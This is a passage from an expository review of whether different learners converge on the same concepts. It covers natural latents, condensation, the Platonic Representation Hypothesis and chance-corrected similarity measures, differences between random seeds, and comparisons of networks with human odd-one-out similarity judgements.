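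It also doesn't show that a natural latent exists for any given pair of observations. A mother's height partly predicts her daughter's, but no quantity we could calculate from either height alone accounts for the whole connection between them.

It also doesn't show that people or networks use natural latents where they exist, though Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that they do. A natural latent contains the least information that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information that satisfies redundancy, so it should suit a system whose inputs are sometimes missing or wrong. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless the children had already narrowed down what it could mean. This is good evidence that people share many concepts,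 but it doesn't show that those concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy.

Honesty is a harder case than a coin's bias. Suppose the two parts are a person's conduct this year and next year. Both reflect the person's honesty, but also their kindness, patience and many other traits, so honesty alone does not satisfy mediation. A natural latent would have to contain all of these traits. If Alice and Bob both had such a latent, each could work out the other's, but Bob might divide his into traits that mix honesty with kindness in a way no human language does.

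Critics of Wentworth's programme pointed out in 2023 that even a guaranteed translation may be useless in practice. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were Alice's scrambled by such a function, it would still determine hers, but nobody could compute hers from it. Wentworth agreed that his results had left out how a system encodes its concepts. Information theory in general has this limitation. According to *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026), it can describe what information a representation preserves but is "largely agnostic" about how the representation is organized.

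The same critics objected that the result depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both near position +1 or both near −1. We can then tell which side they are on from the position of either one. But we could also describe the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them, as physicists often do, and we can't tell the side from the gap. The side therefore satisfies redundancy under the first description but not the second. Wentworth replied that space and time favour some divisions, because things mostly affect what is near them. One critic was not convinced, because describing the pair by their midpoint and gap seemed reasonable too.

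### The things people care about

Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about, such as trees, music and other people, from the values that make people care about them. He once gave at least an 85% chance that his natural abstraction hypothesis is right and covers the things people care about. He was less certain about the values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures, and he does not claim that they are a natural abstraction.

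Whether any capable learner would form the same concepts matters for the hope that networks will learn human values by default. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they would quickly recognize it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere cold. Wentworth expects machines to pick up unfamiliar concepts in the same way. On his view, a machine could know what a person is, what pain is and when someone is in pain, but have no simple concept of how people weigh one person's pain against another's freedom.

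### Does the observer make the concept?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. It describes a game in which an agent moves around a grid of 36 black or white squares and can change the colour of the square it is on. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably treat the grid as two halves instead of storing a separate rule for each square. An agent with plenty of memory could store all 36 rules and would not need the concept of a half.

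Another agent has the same view of the grid and the same memory limit, but it scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so it would probably divide the grid into rim and centre. The two agents' concepts differ only because their goals do. Senses matter too, since a system that sees through a black-and-white camera may never form a concept of blue. The essay suggests several ways to rescue the hypothesis, such as working out how much learners' goals can differ before their concepts do, or dropping the claim that most learners converge. Its defenders could also limit it to learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but it would then come close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

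In a comment on the essay, Wentworth accepted only that learners need similar surroundings. He thought different senses make agreement harder for weak learners, but people can't see infrared light or radio waves and still found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He also said that learners with different goals and limits should converge, and that it would count heavily against his hypothesis if they didn't. But he added that their goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the learners must acquire those abilities. Such a learner could in principle do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

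The grid game is therefore not a counterexample, because neither agent needs general abilities to play it. Another commenter noted that if both agents played on the same board, each would have reason to learn the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. These replies are fair, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because whenever a system lacks a supposedly natural concept, a defender can say the system was not general enough.

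Wentworth expects each weaker system to use a subset of a discrete set of natural abstractions, with few concepts in between. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but neither should track a mixture such as the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature. Researchers could test this prediction by looking for such mixtures inside networks.

Another criticism, from 2026, concerns the physics that inspired the hypothesis. Temperature corresponds to the average energy of moving molecules in an ideal gas, but to something different in radiation. Scientific concepts can also change when theories do. Newton's mass is the same for every observer and adds up when objects combine, but no single quantity in Einstein's theory has both properties. The two theories agree closely about everyday objects, so their concepts of mass overlap without being the same. *Dialectics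 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that people on different continents formed similar concepts of stable regularities, but that the boundaries of high-level concepts have repeatedly shifted as inquiry went on.

These examples suggest that agreement between models in familiar conditions is a poor guide to their agreement elsewhere. They don't refute the theorem, which applies only where two models make the same predictions. The data that networks learn from is also limited by what people chose to photograph, which scans they took and where they pointed the satellites. More of this data gives a network a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, so agreement between networks trained on it might reflect our choices as well as the world.

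### Natural or merely convergent?

In May 2026, the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a weaker alternative based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to move fast through water without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The shape a species evolves also depends on the body it starts with. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they evolved a very different shape.

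On this view, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and their concepts may differ when either changes. Some pressures apply to every learner. For example, storing and processing information always takes resources, so shorter descriptions help. An exact description of an apple's atoms would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but describing the apple as a single object with a position and a speed takes only a few. On the essay's account, almost any learner should therefore form the concept of an object, and aliens should discover arithmetic. More specific concepts, such as chairs, money and promises, should form mainly in learners that study the Earth or train on human data.

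The learner's design can also affect which concepts it forms. In the essay's main example, classifiers trained on pictures at several resolutions seemed to form more human-like concepts than ordinary classifiers trained on similar photographs.

If a concept is natural, learners share it because it summarizes something in the world, so even learners with very different designs should share it. If it is merely convergent, learners may share it only because they are alike. Finding that two similar networks share a concept therefore fits both hypotheses equally well. A better test would compare learners that differ in their senses, training and goals but are all capable enough for Wentworth's prediction to apply.

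One commenter found the distinction unclear. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, every learner faces them, and the two hypotheses are nearly the same. They differ only if learners must share more than these pressures to form the same concept, so the answer may vary by concept. The concept of an apple may require very little else in common, while moral concepts may require much more. Another commenter suggested that human cultures share an idea of goodness because people evolved as social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it. The essay leaves open whether the idea of goodness that today's language models learn is natural or only convergent.

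### Sorting information into separate concepts

The theory of natural latents doesn't handle concepts such as honesty well because it treats everything two parts have in common as a single unit. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation divides shared information into separate concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label mentions any of their questions. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

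Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population growth. Both subjects use the same 20 pages of mathematics. Fluid mechanics needs another 50 pages, and population growth needs another 30. The table shows how many pages the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics only | Population growth only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big notebook | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two notebooks, each with the mathematics | 70 | 50 | 120 |
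| Three notebooks, with the mathematics separate | 70 | 50 | 100 |

Only the last arrangement, which treats the mathematics as a separate subject, is best in every column. Ordinary compression would minimize the total amount of text and could leave everything mixed together. Condensation keeps apart things that people may want to know separately. Demski calls this property local relevance in a later essay, *Condensation and relevance* (2026).

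In the mathematical version, latents replace notebooks and bits of uncertainty replace pages. For any set of questions, the latents needed to answer them must contain at least as many bits as the uncertainty about all the answers taken together. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) sums up the claim by saying, roughly, that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it.

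*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) showed that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Every natural latent gives a simple condensation, with one shared concept at the top and the details of each observation below it. For the coin, the bias is at the top and the results of each batch are below. Condensation can also handle several levels. In one example, points on a page form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for the position of each group and each cluster.

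According to Gillen and Chiang, a good condensation is possible only if a few observations, or even one, reveal each shared latent quite precisely. The position of a cluster meets this condition, since any of its points shows roughly where it is. Honesty meets it less well, because one honest act is little evidence of a person's character. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that the rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial.

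In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) is still looking for more realistic examples. One existing example uses many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. With enough observations of each die, the right latents are the biases of the individual dice. Ordinary scenes are harder. A tree and its branches do not differ enough in size for his strictest conditions to separate the concept of the tree's overall shape from that of a branch. He also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points in a scene allow this kind of condensation at all.

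Two learners might then agree in a looser way. Eisenstat considers a path that goes up or down at random at each step. Two learners summarize the path by its height at different moments. They may have no latents in common, but a few of one learner's latents are enough to estimate any one of the other's. If human and machine concepts were related like this, a translation would exist, but a single human word might correspond to several machine concepts.

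Other researchers are looking for shared structure in the models that networks form of their surroundings. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) represents such a model as a transducer, a device that turns a sequence of inputs into outputs as its internal state changes. The paper looks for a smallest transducer that behaves the same way, and reports a result that lends some support to the idea that different networks form similar models.

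By the end of 2025, Wentworth and his co-author had shifted their main focus to what should come after natural latents. Their theory let them say a lot about what information a learner needs to pass along, but much less about how the learner would represent it. They hoped to find out partly by looking inside trained networks, and described that side of the problem as wide open.

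## Do different networks come to represent the world alike?

Wentworth expects capable learners to converge on the same concepts. The Dreyfuses expected separately trained networks to differ, but their evidence came mostly from small networks such as NETtalk. Researchers have since compared dozens of much larger networks, including some trained only on pictures and others trained only on text.

### Comparing two networks on the same inputs

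A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces, which we can write as a list of numbers. Comparing two networks' lists directly makes little sense. The fifth unit of one network has no special connection with the fifth unit of another, and the lists may differ in length. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and ask which inputs each network treats as alike. For a network f, the likeness of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

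K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where the dot again means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Doing this for every pair of n inputs gives a table with n rows and n columns, called a similarity matrix. It describes how one layer groups the inputs. The tangent kernel, by contrast, describes how training on one input would change the output for another.

One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two whole similarity matrices, K and L. After subtracting averages so that every row and column averages zero, it is

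CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all the entries. It is 1 if the matrices are the same apart from scale. Every pair of inputs counts, even pairs that have nothing to do with each other.

Another measure looks only at close neighbours. For each input, it lists the k inputs that each network places nearest and finds what share of them are on both lists. Suppose two networks represent each picture by a single number. Network A puts a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a horse at 3, a bus at 10 and a car at 12. Network B puts the cat at 0, the dog at 4, the horse at 5, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. With k = 2, the lists are:

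| Picture | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| Dog | cat, horse | horse, car | 0.5 |
| Horse | dog, cat | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Bus | car, horse | car, horse | 1 |
| Car | bus, horse | bus, horse | 1 |

The average is 0.8. The distances don't have to match. The cat and the dog, for example, are 1 apart in A and 4 apart in B. Two random lists would share k/(n − 1) of their entries on average, which is half with only five pictures, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

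### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the pictures and texts that networks learn from in place of the shadows that the prisoners see instead of real things.

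They first compared 78 vision models by looking at each model's ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 other visual tasks each model did well. Models that did well on more of the tasks had more neighbours in common with one another than the weaker models did.

This comparison does not separate the models' strength from their design and training data. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained on many different sets of images, some of them artificial. Another 17 were vision transformers trained on large collections of photographs. The strongest models were probably mostly transformers, so their representations may have been alike because their designs and training data were alike.

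Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that the two kinds of model shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten pictures they placed nearest to a given one. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the disagreement comes from what captions leave out.

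Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. Third, networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

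The first reason is the most direct answer to the Dreyfuses, because each added task rules out some of the connection strengths that fitted the earlier tasks. The second assumes that a single best representation exists. Under the third, networks would converge partly because they share a preference for certain solutions, so their similarity would reflect the networks as well as the world.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world. They consider learners that judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. The best representation for this job satisfies

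f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two together. Suppose a and b each make up 1% of observations. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.01% of the pairs, so if they actually form 0.1%, the ratio is 10. A learner that sees pictures and one that reads descriptions will find the same ratios, and so the same similarity matrix, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description, both different from those of every other event. Real data breaks this condition. Captions omit most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to see what picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

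### How chance makes large networks look alike

Some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and identified the networks' width and depth as causes.

To see the effect of width, imagine two networks whose activity is pure noise. In a narrow layer, some inputs look more alike than others by accident, and the accidents differ between the networks. In a very wide layer the accidents average out, and every input looks about equally unlike every other. Both similarity matrices then have large values on the diagonal, where each input meets itself, and nearly equal values everywhere else. CKA treats this as a close match. For n inputs and two layers of width d, the score is about

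d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, networks with nothing in common score 0.43 if their layers are 768 units wide and 0.80 if their layers are 4,096 units wide. Width also inflates the score when the networks do have something in common.

Depth can inflate similarity scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. They do this because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network give 288 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 288.

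Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs. They match each picture with the wrong caption, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this hundreds of times. The networks' activity stays the same, so the shuffled scores show how much agreement comes from width and depth alone. If s is the real score and c is a cutoff that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

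(s − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if s is below c. Suppose two narrow networks score 0.55 with a cutoff of 0.43, and two wide ones score 0.84 with a cutoff of 0.80. The wide pair looks much more alike, but the corrected scores are 0.21 and 0.20.

They then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions using 204 pairs of models. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the language model's ability.

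| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| 10 nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours in common | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the evidence for growing agreement between whole similarity matrices disappeared. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, but their agreement no longer rose systematically as the models improved. The neighbour scores hardly changed, because the share of neighbours two networks have in common by chance does not depend on their width. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on this measure, so their central finding held up better than the broad claim they drew from it.

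Two networks can place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues also compared models using a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close inputs, and after correction most pairs showed no agreement beyond chance. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models.

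### What exactly do the networks share?

The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and takes those distances into account. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counted the links that the two networks' trees share.

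In the example above, A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to bus and bus to car. B's tree is the same except that it links horse to car instead of bus. The networks therefore share three of their four links, or 0.75.

Among the same 204 pairs of models, this agreement also remained after correcting for chance and generally grew with the models' ability. Pairs that shared more neighbours nearly always shared more links, with a rank correlation of 0.968. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, so much of the "global" tree consists of local links.

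The same study then required distances to agree too. It first put each network's distances on a common scale. If the two networks give a shared link distances a and b, the link counts for

e^(−|ln(a/b)| / t)

where a smaller t makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| t | Weight of a link whose distances differ by 10% | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, trees |
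|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 6% |

The last row is less dramatic than it sounds, because at that setting even a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 0.37. The first row suggests that distances for shared links usually differ by well under a factor of two. More capable models' advantage over weaker ones shrank as the test became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence on distances.

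*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), offers an explanation for this pattern. On their account, each thing has a few of many possible attributes. A network gives each attribute its own direction, which is a list of numbers, and represents a thing as a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes. A cat and a dog share attributes such as being furry and being a pet, so any good network will put them near each other. Their distance depends on the weights, which vary with the network's design and training.

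Researchers used sparse autoencoders to split models' representations into parts, and the parts often matched better between models than the whole representations did. Representations of common words also matched better than those of rare words. The mismatch seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does with sample size, so a word four times as common would have about half the mismatch. Networks therefore seem to differ most in how they represent things that were rare in their training data.

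Bangachev and colleagues also think part of the link between width and similarity is real, because a wider layer lets a network separate attributes more cleanly. This is compatible with the shuffling results, which concern how much of the similarity could arise by chance.

### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that text models' representations have enough in common for a program to translate between them without any matched examples. These representations, called embeddings, are lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage, and search programs use them to find passages with similar meanings. Different models' embeddings of the same passage usually look unrelated.

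Jha and colleagues took one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. They trained a translator to produce embeddings that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, to recover the original embedding after translating there and back, and to preserve how similar passages were to each other. They gave the translator no information about which embeddings had the same meaning.

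They then translated embeddings of new passages and looked for the closest match to each among 8,192 real embeddings from the other model. Across the 20 directions of translation between five models, the closest match was the correct one between 82% and 100% of the time. Some directions were easy because three of the models came from the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation. In most of the other directions, almost no matches were correct before translation.

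This goes further than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which leaves open whether anyone could find the translation. It also creates a security risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them and recover information about the original texts.

The translators had learned from search questions and passages from Wikipedia. They still usually worked on tweets, but many did badly on medical records:

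| Translation | Similar text | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both based on BERT) | 100% | 100% |
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 51% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |

Even in the last row, the right record ranked far higher than it would have by chance. The failures may mean that the models represent medical text differently, or only that the translators had not learned that part of the space. Either way, a close match on familiar text did not guarantee one on unfamiliar text.

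### Do networks that look alike behave alike?

Two networks can have identical representations and still give different answers, because the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer, can differ between them. In the earlier example of red squares and blue circles, two networks could represent shape and colour identically, while one final layer relied on shape and the other on colour. Their similarity matrices would be the same, but they would disagree about every red circle.

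A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back examples but behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). The Dreyfuses described much the same problem when they wrote that the training examples leave a network's connection strengths undetermined.

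In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, repeating the process 100 times on the same examples. All 100 copies started from the same trained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random order of the examples.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy that scored 0% was consistently wrong, whereas guessing would sometimes have been right.

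The copies fell into two groups on sentence pairs with the same words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used the sentences' grammar and did relatively well, while the other treated a sentence as little more than a collection of words. Later researchers could recover almost the same groups from the connection strengths alone. They could gradually change the strengths of one copy into those of another in the same group while the network kept working well, but they found no such easy path between copies in different groups.

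This closely matches what the Dreyfuses predicted, since each group generalized by its own definition and the usual test did not distinguish them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may need stronger built-in preferences to reduce the variation. That raises the designer's dilemma again, about how much to restrict a network in advance.

Newer results show more agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged. In larger models they later became more alike again, but in smaller ones they never did. Predictions agreed more reliably on common words, and on words such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and words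 that carry most of the meaning. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four small models with different seeds had very similar large-scale internal structure but developed differently in detail.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three models with different seeds on grammar tests, across thousands of combinations of test and training condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, though in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16. The scale is designed to shrink differences near or below chance. Accuracies of 0% and 50% would be only 0.07 apart, so the scale could hide some of the kind of variation that McCoy and colleagues found.

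Choosing the best of many networks does not always solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to a picture will not alter an image classifier's answer. Random seeds that produced good networks on one set of handwritten digits also did so on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The Dreyfuses had suspected that researchers were publicizing lucky networks, and in the Mars case some of a lucky network's advantage did not carry over to new pictures.

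The brothers were therefore right that networks with the same training can differ sharply on new cases, but wrong if they meant that this is usual. Large networks mostly agree on cases like those that training covered well. They can still disagree on cases that separate two cues that went together in training, but such disagreements barely change a score averaged over a thousand ordinary inputs.

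### The same world or the same data?

Vision models and language models tend to represent the same items as similar, even though the vision models were trained only on pictures and the language models only on text. Memorizing the same files therefore can't explain the agreement. Huh and colleagues attribute it to the fact that pictures and text describe the same world.

But people chose what to record in both pictures and text. Someone photographs a cat on a sofa, or writes a sentence about one, because they find it worth recording, so the networks' agreement could come from this shared selection as well as from the world itself.

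Several findings suggest that how alike networks become depends heavily on their training data. Networks agree more on words that people write more often, and how often people write a word can differ from how often the thing it names occurs. The comparison of 52 models found that shared data also seems to partly explain why image classifiers make the same errors. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an influence too, since they often want systems that work like people and choose designs accordingly.

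The structure of the world could still help explain why networks agree. Common data can make networks agree on a regularity only if the data contains it, and many regularities in photographs come from the world. Cameras record that the parts of a cat move together whether or not the photographer cares. To separate the world's influence from that of human selection, researchers could train networks on recordings that nobody selected for human interest, such as pictures from randomly placed cameras or from sensors that detect light we can't see. If these networks grouped things as the others do, human selection could not be the whole explanation.

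*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meanings but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic account of it. It argues that the events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them. At most, representations could converge to some body of knowledge about those events, and Huh and colleagues don't describe that knowledge clearly enough. This is a fair criticism of how they state the hypothesis, but it doesn't affect their measurements.

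*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more practical difficulty that likeness scores can't show what a representation is about. If two networks have seen cows only on grass, both may place the pictures of cows close together, whether they detect the cows or the grass. Two networks that rely on the same shortcut can therefore score as highly as two that have learned the intended concept.

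For some concepts, the contrast between world and data only partly holds. A promise, unlike a cat, exists only because people treat certain words as binding, so a record of how people make, keep and break promises is a record of promises themselves. The comparisons between pictures and captions don't test such concepts well, since a promise, like a belief in freedom of speech, is hard to photograph.

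## Do networks judge similarity as people do?

Two networks can agree about which pictures are alike and both disagree with people. Researchers can read every activation inside a network but can't do the same with a person, so they usually compare networks with people by the choices each makes. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair.

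The third object supplies a context, which partly meets Goodman's demand to know in what respect two things are alike. People group a dog with a cat when the third object is a candelabra, but they may group the dog with a wolf when the third object is the cat. They also don't have to rate similarity with a number, which each of them might do on a different scale.

Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with everyday names. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes how Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about these objects from 12,340 people online. The objects can form about 1.06 billion groups of three, and the choices cover less than half a per cent of these groups. Researchers estimate the rest by finding a small number of dimensions that explain the choices.

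### From choices to dimensions

A program gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, with one number for each dimension. No number can be negative, and the program keeps most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects is

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

and the predicted probability that people will pair a with b, leaving c as the odd one out, is

e^(S_ab) / (e^(S_ab) + e^(S_ac) + e^(S_bc))

The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the probabilities fit people's choices. The dimensions have no preset meanings. Researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on that dimension.

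Suppose the program has found three dimensions and given five objects these numbers:

| Object | Animal | Metal | Furnishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Candelabra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knife | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the cat, dog and candelabra, the method predicts that people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out about 96% of the time. The knife, table and candelabra are harder, because the candelabra shares one dimension with each of the others. The method predicts that 42% of people will pick the knife, 42% the table and 16% the candelabra. When applied to people's real choices, such methods find 66 to 68 dimensions. Some describe what kind of thing an object is, such as food, and others describe how it looks, such as red.

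Disagreement between people limits how often any model can be right. If the knife is the most common choice in a triplet and 42% of people pick it, even a perfect model can't predict more than 42% of the choices for that triplet. To find the limit for the whole collection, Hebart and colleagues gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, was about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. A network that scores 60% is therefore about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

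### Does size or training matter more?

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested many vision networks on an earlier set of 1.46 million choices. The two pictures with the closest representations counted as the network's most similar pair, and the third counted as its odd one out.

Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately hardly agreed with people any more about similarity (the correlation was only 0.099). Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did, and different architectures trained in the same way scored about the same. The training data and the objective, which is the score that training is designed to improve, made much more difference. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, came closest to human judgements. Two other sets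 of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, gave the same results.

Two of Dreyfus's three constraints on how people generalize, experience and satisfaction, roughly correspond to a network's data and objective, which strongly affected these results. The third, architecture, had essentially no effect, but the architectures compared resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a brain.

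Muttenthaler and colleagues then let each network's features count for more or less. They multiplied its representations by a table of numbers W, fitted to some of the human choices, so that the similarity of two pictures became

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

The fitting brought the networks much closer to people on objects it had not used, and on the two other sets of judgements. The networks therefore already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently. The best ones reached 60% to 61.5%. Their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, but size had little effect on this figure, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap.

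The remaining gap varied by category. Networks represented food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne look little alike but belong to the same human institution. Training on captions or on a very large collection of pictures helped a lot with sports equipment. On triplets where people's answers should be very consistent, networks trained in these ways made almost no mistakes even before the reweighting.

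### Too visual or not visual enough

A single score doesn't show why a network and a person disagree. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore derived dimensions for a network in the same way as for people. They used VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet, and simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices on 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. The method gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

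Two experts sorted the dimensions by whether they were mainly about appearance or meaning, without knowing which came from people and which from the network. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while more of the network's were about appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though CLIP, which had learned from captions, showed it less.

The similarity matrices of VGG-16 and people had a correlation of 0.55. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. One of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals, but some animals scored very low on it while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. The network and people also often picked the same odd one out for different reasons, so their agreement on one triplet is weak evidence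 that they will agree on the next.

Language models differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 4.7 million triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received a written description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the pictures. Du and colleagues then derived 66 dimensions for each model. These predicted 57% of ChatGPT's choices and 63% of Gemini's, compared with noise ceilings of 65% and 74%, which were estimated by repeating questions. The figures show that each model chose fairly consistently, though not necessarily as people do.

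Du and colleagues matched the models' dimensions with people's. Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only people had separate dimensions for red, white and black, while the models divided things into finer kinds, such as livestock and wild animals. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective.

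Both models are now old, and a model given pictures had already come closer to people's judgments than one given only descriptions. The weights that separate networks from people therefore depend on training, and no single bias explains the difference. A conference abstract, *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on only 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% for guessing. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (February 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognized objects very well but were bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes.

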